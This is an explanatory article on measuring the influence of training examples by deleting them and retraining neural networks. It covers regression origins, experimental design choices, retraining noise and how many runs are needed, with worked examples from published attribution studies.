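# Measuring how much training examples matter by deleting them and retraining the neural network

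## What deleting a training example and retraining measures

The most direct way to find out what a training example contributed to a neural network is to remove it, retrain the network from scratch and compare the new model with the old one. Statisticians began doing this with regression lines in the 1970s. Researchers now do it with image classifiers and small language models, sometimes to explain a particular prediction, and often to check faster methods that estimate an example's contribution without retraining.

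The examples a model learns from make up its *training set*. For an image classifier, an example is a picture together with a label such as "cat". The network uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn the picture into one score for each possible label. Training processes the examples in small batches and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the *loss*, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Training one model from start to finish is a *training run*. The initial weights, the order of the examples, and any cropping or flipping of the pictures (data augmentation) are chosen at random, and a number called the *seed* fixes all of these choices. Two runs on the same data with different seeds produce different models.

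To compare two models, an experimenter runs both on the same input, called the *query*, and records a measurement, called the *readout*. The query is usually a test example that neither model trained on. Common readouts are the loss on the query, whether the model classified the query correctly, and the *margin*, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong class. The margin is positive when the model is right, and larger when it is right by more.

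### The leave-one-out effect and its sign

The *leave-one-out effect* of a training example is the readout without the example minus the readout with it:

effect of example i on query q = (readout on q after training without i) − (readout on q after training with i)

The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) defines the effect on the loss as the retrained model's loss minus the original model's loss. The meaning of the sign depends on the readout. Suppose a network classifies photographs as cats or dogs, and the model trained on everything gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 for a query photograph of a cat. After one training photograph is deleted, the retrained model gives "cat" a probability of only 0.7. The loss, here minus the natural logarithm of that probability, rises from 0.223 to 0.357, so the effect on the loss is +0.134. The margin, which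 with two classes is normally the logarithm of the odds, falls from 1.386 to 0.847, so the effect on the margin is −0.539. Both changes show that the deleted photograph had been helping, so a positive effect indicates a helpful example when the readout is the loss but a harmful one when it is the margin.

Published numbers need to be read with some care because not everyone subtracts in the same order. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) defines the ordinary leave-one-out effect as the loss with the example minus the loss without it, but reverses the order for its own variant.

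An example can help with one query and hurt with another, and its label doesn't reliably predict which. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, studied a simple classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. They used influence functions, which estimate the effect of a deletion from derivatives instead of retraining. By that estimate, many training images of a 7 made the classifier worse at recognising a particular test image of a 7. The model treated one of these harmful 7s as very different from the test image.

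The effect also depends on what else is in the training set. If the data contain two copies of a photograph, deleting one may have almost no effect, even though both copies moved the weights during training. Hammoudeh and Lowd write that a coreset, a small subset chosen to stand in for a whole training set, is a sufficient set of examples, whereas most methods for estimating influence are meant to identify necessary ones, whose absence would hurt even if many other examples remained. A leave-one-out effect near zero shows that the model could do without the example, but not that the model learned nothing from it.

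### Origin in linear regression

Welsch and Kuh (1977) complained in *Linear Regression Diagnostics* that economists with computers had become too distant from their data. They thought a researcher with a desk calculator was more likely to notice an unusual observation than one who loaded a tape and ran a regression package. One remedy they proposed was to delete or alter one data point and see how the outputs changed. In their view, a point that mattered a great deal might be an error in the records or the most informative observation in the set.

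The same year, Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a measure of how far the fitted coefficients move when one point is deleted. One of Cook's two examples used six economic variables to explain yearly employment figures from 1947 to 1962. Deleting 1951 moved the coefficients most, and deleting 1956, the worst-fitting year, moved them much less. Cook also extended the measure to the predicted value at any chosen input, which is the regression counterpart of an effect on a query. Hammoudeh and Lowd trace the leave-one-out effect to a later book, Cook and Weisberg's (1982) *Residuals and Influence in Regression*, where it is called case deletion diagnostics.

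Measuring the effect of every point in a set of n seems to call for n + 1 regressions, one on the full data and one for each deletion. Linear regression by least squares doesn't need them. Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, give the change in a point's own fitted value when that point goes:

fitted value with the point − fitted value without it = h·e / (1 − h)

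Here e is the residual, the observed value minus the fitted value from the full data. The *leverage*, h, is the weight of a point's observed value in its own fitted value. It lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the points' inputs, so a point whose input is far from the others has high leverage whatever its outcome. The formula subtracts in the opposite order from the leave-one-out effect defined above, so its sign is reversed.

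The simplest case is a regression with no inputs, which fits a single constant, the mean, to the data. The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4. Without the 10 it is 2, so the fitted value falls by 2. Each number has a weight of one quarter in the mean, so h = 1/4, and the residual of the 10 is 10 − 4 = 6. The formula gives (1/4 × 6) / (3/4) = 2, the same answer without refitting. The leave-one-out effect on the fitted value is −2 because the value falls.

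The formula works because deleting a point gives the same line as keeping all n points and moving that point's observed value onto the line fitted without it. A point on that line has no residual, so adding it to the fit doesn't move the line. If the fitted value changes by d, the observed value has moved by e + d. The fitted value moves h times as far as the observed value, so d = h(e + d), and solving for d gives the formula. In the example, the observed value moves from 10 to 2, a distance of 8, and the fitted value moves a quarter as far, which is 2.

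Hoaglin and Welsch applied this to ten wooden beams, predicting each beam's strength from its specific gravity and moisture content. Beam 6 had the largest residual, 0.450, but the lowest leverage, 0.148, and deleting it changed its fitted strength by only 0.078. Beam 4 had a residual of −0.167 and a leverage of 0.604, and deleting it changed its fitted strength by 0.256. Looking for large residuals would have missed beam 4, because a high-leverage point pulls the fit towards itself, which makes its own residual smaller.

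### Why a neural network has no such formula

The shortcut relies on two properties of least squares. Each fitted value is a weighted sum of the observed values, and the squared error has a single lowest point, which the fit always reaches. Neither generally holds for a neural network. A *convex* loss is shaped like a bowl, so steps downhill from anywhere lead towards the same bottom. A neural network's loss is not convex and has many low places. The seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the examples, which determine which low place a run approaches.

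Training usually stops before the weights settle. Engineers may stop a run early, and Wang and colleagues point out that large language models are often trained on each example only once. The effect of deleting an example can then depend on when training stops and whether the example would have come early or late. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a text about quantum computing that appears early in training. It has less influence on the final model if many similar texts follow than if few do.

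Koh and Liang's derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss is strictly convex and that the weights are exactly at its minimum, so for a neural network the result is an approximation whose accuracy needs checking. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) draws the general lesson from such work that one should keep the quantity one wants to know separate from the method of approximating it. Retraining is valuable because it measures the quantity itself and assumes nothing about the shape of the loss.

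Two training runs on identical data can give different results, so the effect of deleting an example has to be defined in a way that accounts for this randomness. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) expresses the readout of a single run as an expected value, which depends only on the training set and the query, plus noise that averages to zero over the random choices of training. On this view, the leave-one-out effect is the difference between the expected values with and without the example. A single pair of runs can't separate this difference from the noise, but averaging over many seeds gives a close estimate.

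Wang and colleagues ask what would have happened in one particular training run if a given example had been missing from the step at which it appeared, with the starting weights and all other examples unchanged. This is a sensible question about a model that already exists and won't be trained again. Most deletion experiments instead try to measure the average effect across runs. The two effects can differ, and neither can substitute for the other.

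*LoRIF* (2026), a paper on a more efficient way of scoring training examples, includes an experiment that deleted passages and retrained the model. The model was GPT2-small, a language model, trained on 1,024 passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text. The experimenters picked 50 passages at random to delete. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on all the passages and 50 more that each left out one of the chosen passages, for a total of 2,550 runs. They used 487 held-out blocks of text as queries. Because they chose the 50 passages before scoring any of them, the comparison was not limited to passages that some method had already flagged as important.

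### Leave-one-out cross-validation and "remove and retrain"

Leave-one-out cross-validation uses the same deletions to estimate how well the fitting procedure predicts unseen data. It fits a model without example i, records that model's error on example i, repeats this for every example and averages the errors.

With the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, deleting the 10 lowers the mean from 4 to 2. The deletion experiment records this change of 2, whereas cross-validation records the error of 8 in predicting the deleted 10. Repeating this for the other three numbers gives an average squared error of about 22.2, which measures the whole procedure rather than the effect of any one number. In linear regression, leverage again makes the refits unnecessary. Stanford's course notes *Leave one out cross-validation (LOOCV)* give the error on a held-out point as e / (1 − h), where e is the point's residual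 in the full fit and h is its leverage. For the 10, this is 6 / (3/4) = 8.

*Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) proves that, for linear models fitted by least squares, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population, rather than the error of the model at hand. A leave-one-out effect, by contrast, concerns one specific example in one actual training set.

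The "remove and retrain" test in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) removes input features rather than training examples. It blanks out the supposedly important pixels in every image and retrains the network on the altered images.

### One query, the deleted example, or overall accuracy

The same retrained models can answer three questions, depending on where the experimenter takes the readout.

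Much of the literature on influence is about how a model would have handled a particular input if it had been trained without a particular example. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this pointwise influence, and it is the form relevant to explaining a prediction.

The query can also be the deleted example itself, in which case the comparison is between models trained with and without that example. If a photograph of a dog is mislabeled "cat", a network may predict "cat" when the photograph is in its training set and "dog" when it is not. Hammoudeh and Lowd define memorization as this influence of an example on itself, and memorization scores measure it. The regression formula above also describes a point's effect on its own prediction. Because h / (1 − h) is never negative, deleting a point from a least-squares fit either moves the prediction away from that point's observed value or leaves it unchanged.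 One would expect the same of neural networks on average, but no theorem guarantees it for a given run.

The third possible readout is overall accuracy, the share of a whole test set that the model classifies correctly. The effect of a deletion is then the average of its effects on the individual test examples, so gains on some cancel losses on others. If a training example decides whether the model classifies just one of 10,000 test pictures correctly, deleting it shifts accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, which is too little to notice.

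## How to set up a deletion experiment

Two experimenters can delete the same example from the same training set and correctly report different effects, because there is more than one way to "train again without it". They may differ in whether they are asking about a particular model or the training procedure in general, and in whether they retrain from scratch or continue from the finished model. Removing an example can also shift the remaining examples into different batches, unless the code prevents it.

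### One trained model or the average model

Suppose a bank wants to know whether a certain loan record led its network to reject an applicant. The bank would repeat the original training run without that record, keeping every random choice the same, including the initial weights and the order of examples. If the bank were instead deciding whether to keep the record for next year's network, it would need the average effect over many seeds, because next year's run will have a new seed. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) calls this average the expected leave-one-out score and treats it as an average treatment effect, the quantity that a medical trial estimates for a drug.

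Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate the two questions with a standard decomposition. Take any rule that predicts the readout after a given deletion, and average its squared error over seeds:

average squared error = (prediction − average readout)² + variance of the readout across seeds

A better rule can shrink the first term but not the second. If the readout averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the best possible prediction is 2.0, and its average squared error is still 0.09. Fixing all the random choices removes the second term, because each training set then leads to exactly one model. Ilyas and Engstrom call this the single-model setting. They point out that averaging the exact effects on individual models over seeds would give the average effect, but that the average doesn't determine the effect on any one model. For example, effects of +0.4 on one model and −0.3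 on another average to +0.05.

Answering the single-model question requires an exact rerun, so the experimenter needs the original code and the original order of examples. The answer can also be fragile. Ilyas and Engstrom restrict their method to training procedures that respond smoothly to an example's weight, meaning roughly that doubling a small change in the weight doubles the change in the readout. They note that many standard procedures are not smooth. If the procedure isn't smooth, the single-model effect is still true of that run, but halving the example's weight instead of deleting it might have moved the readout the other way. A claim about what an example generally does for a kind of network therefore needs the average.

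### Taking the example out

Removing an example from the data file can also change the order and batching of the remaining examples and the number of weight updates, and the measured effect would then include these changes. With 1,024 examples in batches of 8, there are 128 batches per *epoch*, or pass through the training set. If the 20th example in the order is removed, code that fills batches one after another moves the 25th example from the fourth batch into the third, the 33rd from the fifth into the fourth, and so on to the end. Code that shuffles the shortened list may produce an unrelated order even with the same seed. With 1,025 examples, the deletion would also cut the number of batches, and so the number of weight updates, from 129 to 128 per epoch.

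The alternative is to leave the example in its batch and multiply its loss by zero. In Ilyas and Engstrom's definition, each example has a weight, deletion sets that weight to 0, and the batches stay in the same order. The experimenter still has to check how the code averages the loss. If it divides by the number of remaining examples, deleting one from a batch of 8 raises each other example's share of that update from 1/8 to 1/7. Keeping the divisor at 8 avoids this.

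In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) spread the deletion of an example over the whole epoch. They subtracted the example's loss, divided by the number of training examples, from the loss of every batch. With 1,000 examples in batches of 100, an example normally adds 1/100 of its loss to one batch, and subtracting 1/1,000 of its loss from each of the ten batches removes the same total. The cancellation is only approximate, because the weights change between batches. They believe this method also reduces randomness, since chance decides which batch an example falls into.

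The number of updates matters more when the deletion is large. Besides its leave-one-out experiment, *LoRIF* describes one that deleted up to a quarter of 232,585 passages and trained for three epochs each time. At a batch size of 8, deleting a quarter of the passages cuts the updates per epoch from about 29,100 to about 21,800. Deleting the quarter with the highest LoRIF scores, which should be the most helpful passages, raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text) by an average of 13.1 over ten queries. Some of that rise could come from the shorter training, as *LoRIF* acknowledges. But deleting the lowest-scoring quarter shortened training equally and lowered perplexity by 4.2. The gap of 17.4 between the two deletions can't come from the number of updates, so it is better evidence than either comparison with the full-data model.

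### Retraining from scratch or continuing from the finished model

Continuing to train a finished network takes less compute than retraining from scratch. The experimenter starts from the finished weights, trains for a while longer without the example and sees what changes. Koh and Liang checked their influence estimates for a small convolutional network this way, training for 30,000 more steps after each deletion.

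For a strictly convex loss trained to its minimum, the starting point makes no difference, so retraining and continued training give the same answer. For a neural network they usually differ, because the finished model has already learned from the example and further training without it may not undo that. Wei and colleagues say that retraining measures an example's *contribution* to the model, whereas continued training measures the model's *sensitivity* to the example. They recommend continued training when only the final model is available, as with many downloaded models, because retraining is then impossible.

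Continued training also needs a control. Most networks stop before the loss reaches its minimum, so further training would change them even if nobody deleted anything. Koh and Liang's network had trained for 500,000 steps, and another 500,000 still reduced its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, regard this change as a nuisance, because it reflects longer training and not the missing example. The natural correction is to continue a second copy on the full data for equally long:

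sensitivity to example i = (readout after continuing without i) − (readout after continuing on everything)

Wei and colleagues averaged over 100 random orders of the examples, but on two of their six datasets this correction still left an offset that shifted every example's score and varied from epoch to epoch. For their main results, they instead subtracted the mean readout of all the deletion runs. This removes the offset but forces the scores to average zero, so a score shows only whether an example matters more or less than the others in the experiment.

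Bae and colleagues changed the training objective instead. During the continued training, they replaced the original labels with the finished model's predictions and penalised large changes to the weights. The finished model is already optimal for this objective, so only the deletion causes its weights to change. Bae and colleagues call the result the proximal Bregman response function.

A method that needs less computation can look good or useless depending on which procedure it is compared with. Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random examples, one at a time, from the training data of each of five networks that classify handwritten digits. They compared influence-function estimates with the measured changes in test loss, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and near 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.12 for retraining from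 scratch, from −0.51 to 0.58 for ordinary continued training, and from 0.52 to 0.99 for the modified objective. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people usually have in mind.

That is probably right, but the low correlations for retraining are weaker evidence than they appear. Bae and colleagues did not average over seeds, and noise in the measured effects moves a correlation towards zero even when the estimates are good. Wei and colleagues found a similar contrast on two small tables of engineering data. Scores computed from gradients were nearly uncorrelated with the results of retraining from scratch but agreed much better with the results of continued training.

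An experimenter who continues training from a finished model must also choose how long to train. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the simplest gradient scores matched the results of continued training well at first and less well as training went on. No length is obviously correct, so the experimenter should report results for several. Retraining from scratch is the appropriate procedure for this reference's question of what an example did for a network.

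### Shared or independent seeds

A full-data run and a deletion run can use the same seed or different seeds. With the same seed, they begin with the same weights and see the remaining examples in the same order. Suppose that seed 1 gives a loss of 3.10 with the example and 3.12 without it, and seed 2 gives 3.30 and 3.31. Comparing runs that share a seed gives effects of 0.02 and 0.01. Comparing runs with different seeds gives 3.31 − 3.10 = 0.21 and 3.12 − 3.30 = −0.18. Both pairs of effects average 0.015, but each same-seed effect is much closer to that average.

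The variance of a difference equals the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. Sharing seeds between the runs with and without the example doesn't change the expected effect, but it reduces the variance of the estimate to the extent that seeds that give a high loss with the example also give a high loss without it. If the two runs become very different after the first missing example, sharing seeds may help little.

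Independent seeds can also work, given enough runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) tested this on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, choosing seeds independently for the full-data and deletion runs. The correlation between predicted and measured average effects approached 90% as the number of seeds rose into the hundreds. Few experimenters can do hundreds of runs per deletion on a larger network, so sharing seeds is the sensible default. Sharing seeds takes no extra computation if the code keeps the remaining examples in their original batches. If the code reshuffles after a deletion, two runs with the same seed number share little beyond their initial weights.

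Reusing seeds can mislead an experimenter who checks a quick estimate of an effect against a more thorough one. If the experimenter computes both from some of the same models, the two will agree partly because they contain the same noise. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* avoids this by using one set of seeds for the reference values and another for the estimates under evaluation. For the image dataset CIFAR-10, each set had 20 seeds.

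### When in training the example appears

The seed also decides when the network sees each example, and that can change the effect. Wang and colleagues study the deletion of an example from one step of one run. For a model with a single weight trained by plain gradient descent, the approximation they use becomes

change in query loss ≈ η × (slope of query loss) × (1 − η₁h₁)(1 − η₂h₂)… × (slope of example's loss)

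Deleting the example shifts the weight at the step where it appeared by η times the slope of the example's loss, where η is the learning rate at that step. Each later step k multiplies the shift by 1 − ηₖhₖ, where ηₖ is the learning rate at step k and hₖ is the curvature of the loss on that step's batch. Multiplying the remaining shift by the slope of the query loss at the end of training gives the change in the readout.

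If every later factor is 0.99, 37% of the shift remains after 100 further steps and less than 1% after 500, which would make the last examples matter most. But a neural network's loss can also curve downwards, which makes h negative and the factor greater than 1, so an early shift can grow. The slopes also change during training.

Wang and colleagues applied the full version of this approximation to Pythia-410M, a language model that they trained on 1% of the Pile, a large collection of text. Estimated influence was high very briefly at the start of training, then low for a long stretch, and rose gradually to a high level again towards the end. They estimated this without retraining the model. A separate training experiment gives these estimates some support. When they picked high-quality batches only during the first 4% or less of training, they got about half the benefit of picking them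 throughout. This shows that the choice of early data matters, but it doesn't directly measure the effect of deleting a single early example.

Two identical copies of a text can have different effects if one comes early in training and the other late, but an ordinary influence function gives them the same score because it uses only the final model. An experiment with one fixed order measures an example's effect at its particular position. Reshuffling the data for each seed averages over positions, which is better for measuring the effect of the example itself. If the real training procedure uses a deliberate order, such as general text first and specialised text last, the experiment should keep it. Order matters most for models that see each example only once, because with several epochs every example appears both early and late.

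### Which readout to record

The easiest readout to explain is whether the model classified the query correctly, but it is also the coarsest. In the earlier cat photograph example, the deletion changed both the loss and the margin, but the model classified the photograph correctly with or without the deletion. The share of correct runs over many seeds can reveal smaller effects, but this takes more runs.

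Detecting the effect of a deletion takes more runs if you measure correctness instead of the margin. Suppose the margin on a query is normally distributed across independent runs with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and deleting an example lowers the mean to 0.9. The share of correct runs then falls from 84.1% to 81.6%. For the same confidence, detecting that fall takes about 2.2 times as many runs as detecting the change in the margin. If the mean margin instead falls from 3 to 2.9, nearly every run is correct both before and after the deletion, and detecting the change in correctness takes about 60 times as many runs as detecting the change in the margin.

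The loss is also continuous, but it changes little when the model is confident and correct. With two classes, a drop in the correct class's probability from 0.99 to 0.98 raises the loss by only 0.01, while the margin falls by 0.70. When the model is confidently wrong, the loss can become very large, so a few bad runs may dominate an average. The margin is therefore often better for a classifier. For a language model, the usual readout is the loss averaged over the *tokens* of a passage, the words and word fragments that the model predicts one at a time.

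Some readouts have no sign. To compare retraining procedures, for example, Bae and colleagues also used the average distance between two networks' outputs over the training set. This distance measures how much a deletion changed the model's outputs, but not whether any prediction got better or worse. Experimenters who store each model's full outputs for every query can compute several readouts later. It is still wise to name the main readout in advance, because trying several and reporting the most striking one makes false findings more likely.

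### Choosing the examples before seeing any scores

To check their estimates on the convolutional network, Koh and Liang deleted the 100 training examples with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified test image. The estimated and measured changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86, which is good evidence that the estimates were informative about those 100 examples. The check can't reveal important examples that the method scored near zero, because Koh and Liang didn't delete those. Selecting extreme scores can also produce a higher correlation than random sampling would, since large positive and negative effects are easier to tell apart than small ones.

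Choosing the deletions at random, before computing any scores, avoids both problems. Bae et al., Wei et al. and *LoRIF* all chose theirs at random. But most random examples may have little effect on a given query, so much of the computing time goes to measuring differences that noise can hide. An experimenter who also wants to study large effects can delete a second group, made up of high-scoring examples, and report those results separately.

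### The GPT2-small experiment

*LoRIF* specifies most of these choices for its leave-one-out experiment. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on the full data and 50 models with a single passage deleted from each. Each run lasted three epochs with a batch size of 8 and a learning rate of 0.00003, which gave 384 weight updates. Deleting a passage removed it from three of these updates.

Within a seed, all 51 runs shared their initial weights, the order of passages in each epoch and the division into batches. The batch containing the deleted passage shrank from 8 passages to 7, and later batches stayed the same. The experimenters turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and would have added more variation. They also used deterministic algorithms and switched off TF32, a less precise number format for calculations on graphics processors. These controls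 make it easier to isolate the effect of the deletion, but the results describe training without dropout.

The readout was the loss on each of the 487 query passages, and the measured effect of deleting passage i on query q was

effect = average over 50 seeds of (loss on q without i − loss on q with all passages)

The experiment thus measured each deletion's average effect over seeds, although each difference came from a matched pair of runs. The experimenters computed attribution scores on each of the 50 full-data models and averaged those over seeds too. For each query, they ranked the 50 deletions by score and by measured effect, then computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. They averaged these correlations over all queries.

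| Attribution method | Mean Spearman correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LoRIF | 0.397 | 0.385 to 0.408 |
| LoGRA | 0.365 | 0.353 to 0.377 |

LoRIF modifies an earlier method, LoGRA, and both approximate influence functions with compressed gradients. The scores clearly contain information about the effect of deleting a passage, but with a correlation of 0.4, ranking passages by score still gives a very different order from ranking them by measured effect for a typical query. The correlation doesn't show how much of this disagreement comes from errors in the scores and how much from noise that remains in the measured effects after 50 seeds.

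The experimenters calculated the intervals by resampling the 487 queries while keeping the same 50 deleted passages and 50 seeds, so the intervals show how much the average might change with other queries. A different choice of passages could change it more, and 50 is a small sample of 1,024. LoRIF's lead of 0.032 is reasonably secure for these passages but less so for the whole training set.

For any one query, all 50 effects subtract the same average full-data loss, so their ranking depends only on the 2,500 deletion runs. Sharing seeds across deletions still helps, because a seed that produces unusually high loss in all its runs raises every deletion's average by the same amount. You still need the full-data runs to find the sign and size of each effect, which a rank correlation doesn't measure.

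### What to report

A reader needs the following details to interpret a deletion experiment or repeat it:

- whether the effect concerns one trained model or an average over seeds, and how many seeds
- how the code removed the example, and whether the other examples' batches, their weights within a batch or the number of updates changed
- where each run's initial weights came from, how long it trained and, for continued training, what the control was
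- which random choices the full-data and deletion runs shared, including the order of examples
- the readout, the order of subtraction and how the experimenters chose the queries
- how they chose the deleted examples, and whether they had seen any attribution scores by then
- what the error bars cover: seeds, queries, deleted examples or some combination

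## Random variation between training runs and how many runs are needed

Training twice on the same data with different seeds can change the readout more than a deletion does, so the GPT2-small experiment used 50 seeds for every deletion. This variation between seeds is called *retraining noise*. The larger it is relative to the deletion's effect, the more runs an experiment needs. Measuring the effect of one example in a large training set can take tens of thousands of runs.

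### Where the noise comes from

Three sources are deliberate: the initial weights, the order of the examples and data augmentation. The seed fixes all three.

The fourth source is hardware arithmetic, which the seed doesn't fix. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In the 32-bit number format common in training, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the computer works from left to right, because rounding loses the 1, but comes to 1 if it does the subtraction first. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many small units and may combine the parts in a different order each time, so two runs with the same seed can differ in their last digits. *LoRIF* used deterministic algorithms to prevent this.

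### How a small change early in training grows

A difference in the last digit would be harmless if training shrank it. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured what happens to such differences. They trained a small image classifier, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10. At a chosen point in training, they copied the network, slightly altered the copy's weights, and trained both networks to the end on the same batches with the same augmentation, so that only the alteration could make them differ.

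The main measurement was the *barrier* between the two finished networks. Along the straight path between their final weights, the barrier is the most that the training loss rises above a straight line drawn between the losses at the two ends. Two networks in the same bowl-shaped region of low loss have a barrier of zero, and a high barrier means that they ended in different low-loss regions.

Kwok and colleagues found that altering a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier reliably. Alterations of the same size had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only very large alterations, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, produced any barrier.

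Two networks can have a barrier between them and still behave identically if they contain the same neurons in a different order. Kwok and colleagues therefore reordered one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible, but this didn't lower the barriers. The networks' internal responses to the same images also differed, which suggests that the two runs had learned different functions.

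Deleting an example is an alteration of this kind. It slightly changes the weights at the first step where the example would have appeared. Every example first appears in the first epoch, which is the first 0.5% of a 200-epoch run. A full-data run and a deletion run may therefore separate soon after the missing example, even if they share a seed.

The formula in the previous section, which multiplies a shift by 1 − ηh at each step, gives a rough idea of how this can happen. If the loss curves downwards so that the factor stays at 1.01, a shift grows exponentially, reaching about 21,000 times its original size in 1,000 steps. Kwok and colleagues looked for exponential growth in the barrier and in the distance between the two runs' weights, and found it in neither. The factor evidently doesn't stay constant, and there is no simple formula for how far apart two runs will end up.

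Some training procedures are less sensitive than others. A wider, shallower network was more stable, and so was one with a longer warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate gradually rises. Combining the two helped further but didn't remove the instability. Networks that had already trained on another task were orders of magnitude more stable than networks with random weights, so experiments that delete fine-tuning examples might be less noisy. However, for some language tasks, versions of the language model BERT with more pre-training were less stable during fine-tuning.

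These measurements explain why runs diverge, but they don't give the retraining noise for any particular query. Kwok and colleagues trained their networks long enough to reach similar accuracy. Two networks on opposite sides of a high barrier may have nearly the same loss on one test picture and very different losses on another, so an experimenter has to measure the spread of the readout directly.

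### The number of runs

Let s be the standard deviation of the readout from run to run, and suppose that the experimenter does R runs with the example and R without it. Each set of runs is an *arm* of the experiment. The average of R independent runs has a variance of s²/R. The estimated effect is the difference between two such averages, and if the arms are independent their variances add up to 2s²/R. The *standard error*, the typical distance between the estimate and the true average effect, is the square root of this:

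standard error = s√(2/R)

If the arms share seeds, let ρ be the correlation between the readouts of two runs with the same seed, one from each arm. The covariance then removes part of the variance:

standard error = s√(2(1 − ρ)/R)

Setting an effect of size d equal to k standard errors and solving for R gives the number of runs per arm:

R = 2(1 − ρ)k²s²/d²

Take s = 1 and an effect of 0.02. For the effect to equal two standard errors with independent seeds, R must be 2 × 4 / 0.0004 = 20,000 runs per arm, or 40,000 in total. Sharing seeds helps a great deal if the correlation is high, and not much otherwise:

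| Correlation ρ between runs that share a seed | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 |
| 0.9 | 2,000 |
| 0.99 | 200 |

The number of runs grows with the square of s/d. An effect of 0.2 would need 200 independent runs per arm, and an effect of 0.01 would need 80,000.

With 20,000 runs per arm, the true effect is about two standard errors. The estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it, so an experimenter who accepts only estimates larger than two standard errors will still miss the effect about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, which takes about 39,000 independent runs per arm.

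Nobody knows s or ρ in advance, but the experimenter can estimate s√(2(1 − ρ)) directly by doing a few matched pairs of runs and computing the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. Dividing this estimate by the smallest effect worth detecting, multiplying by k and squaring gives R. With 10 pairs, the estimate is typically wrong by about a quarter and R by about half, so it is wise to allow a margin.

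### Testing every pair in two small datasets

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how often noise hides the effect of a deletion. They used very small training sets so they could delete each example in turn. One had 150 MNIST images covering three handwritten digits, and the other had 500 CIFAR-10 images. They used 900 test images for MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10, which gave 135,000 and 250,000 pairs of a training image and a test image.

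The researchers trained a network with two convolutional layers and deleted an image by multiplying its loss by zero. They did 10 runs for each training set and saved the model after each of the last five epochs, which gave them 50 saved models, or *checkpoints*, trained with each image and 50 trained without it. In one version of the experiment, the 10 runs started from different initial weights. In the other, they started from the same weights and differed only in how the images were divided into batches.

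For each pair of images, Nguyen and colleagues computed a *p-value*, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the measured one if the deletion had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The average p-values over all pairs were:

| Training set | Initial weights vary | Only batch order varies |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 150 images | 0.331 | 0.025 |
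| CIFAR-10, 500 images | 0.692 | 0.487 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that noise often dominates the effect of a single example, and that more of this noise comes from the initial weights than from the batch order. The evidence for the second conclusion comes mostly from MNIST. For CIFAR-10 with only batch order varying, one table in the paper gives an average of 0.487, but two others give 0.623, which is not far from the 0.692 for varying initial weights. Also, an effect that is stable for one set of initial weights may be different for another.

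Every experiment with a convolutional network had some pairs that were much more stable than the average, with low p-values, though they were usually a minority. Nguyen and colleagues found almost none when they fine-tuned a vision transformer, a different kind of image classifier, from pre-trained weights. Its average p-values were 0.786 for MNIST and 0.777 for CIFAR-10, even though only the batch order varied between runs. They attribute this to the model's complexity. A p-value can be high because the noise is large or because the effect is small, so another possible reason is that a model that has already learned from many other pictures depends less on any one new picture.

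The p-values had no simple relationship with training set size. When the initial weights varied, the average p-value on MNIST was 0.058 for 30 images, 0.714 for 90 and 0.331 for 150. It was 0.761 for a sample of 1,000 pairs from the full set of 60,000 training images.

One recommendation is to rely on attribution only for pairs of training and test examples where the noise is small compared with the effect. This is sensible but hard to follow, because finding those pairs requires the repeated retraining that attribution methods are meant to avoid. Some pairs will also look stable by chance. Among 250,000 pairs, a correct test would give about 12,500 p-values below 0.05 even if no deletion had any effect. Testing the selected pairs again with new seeds would help identify these false positives.

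### Checkpoints are not independent runs

The five checkpoints from one run share their initial weights, their batches and nearly all of their training. If two checkpoints from the same run have readouts with a correlation of r, the 50 checkpoints in one arm are worth

50 / (1 + 4r)

independent runs. With r = 0.9 that is about 11, and with identical checkpoints it is 10. Saving more checkpoints can smooth out fluctuations at the end of a run, but it can't show what would have happened with other initial weights.

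Nguyen and colleagues describe a test that subtracts every full-data checkpoint from every deletion checkpoint and computes the variance of the differences. It counts all 50 × 50 = 2,500 differences as separate samples, which goes further than counting 50 checkpoints as 50 runs. This gives a standard error of s√2/50. With ten independent runs per arm, the standard error is s√(2/10), about 16 times larger.

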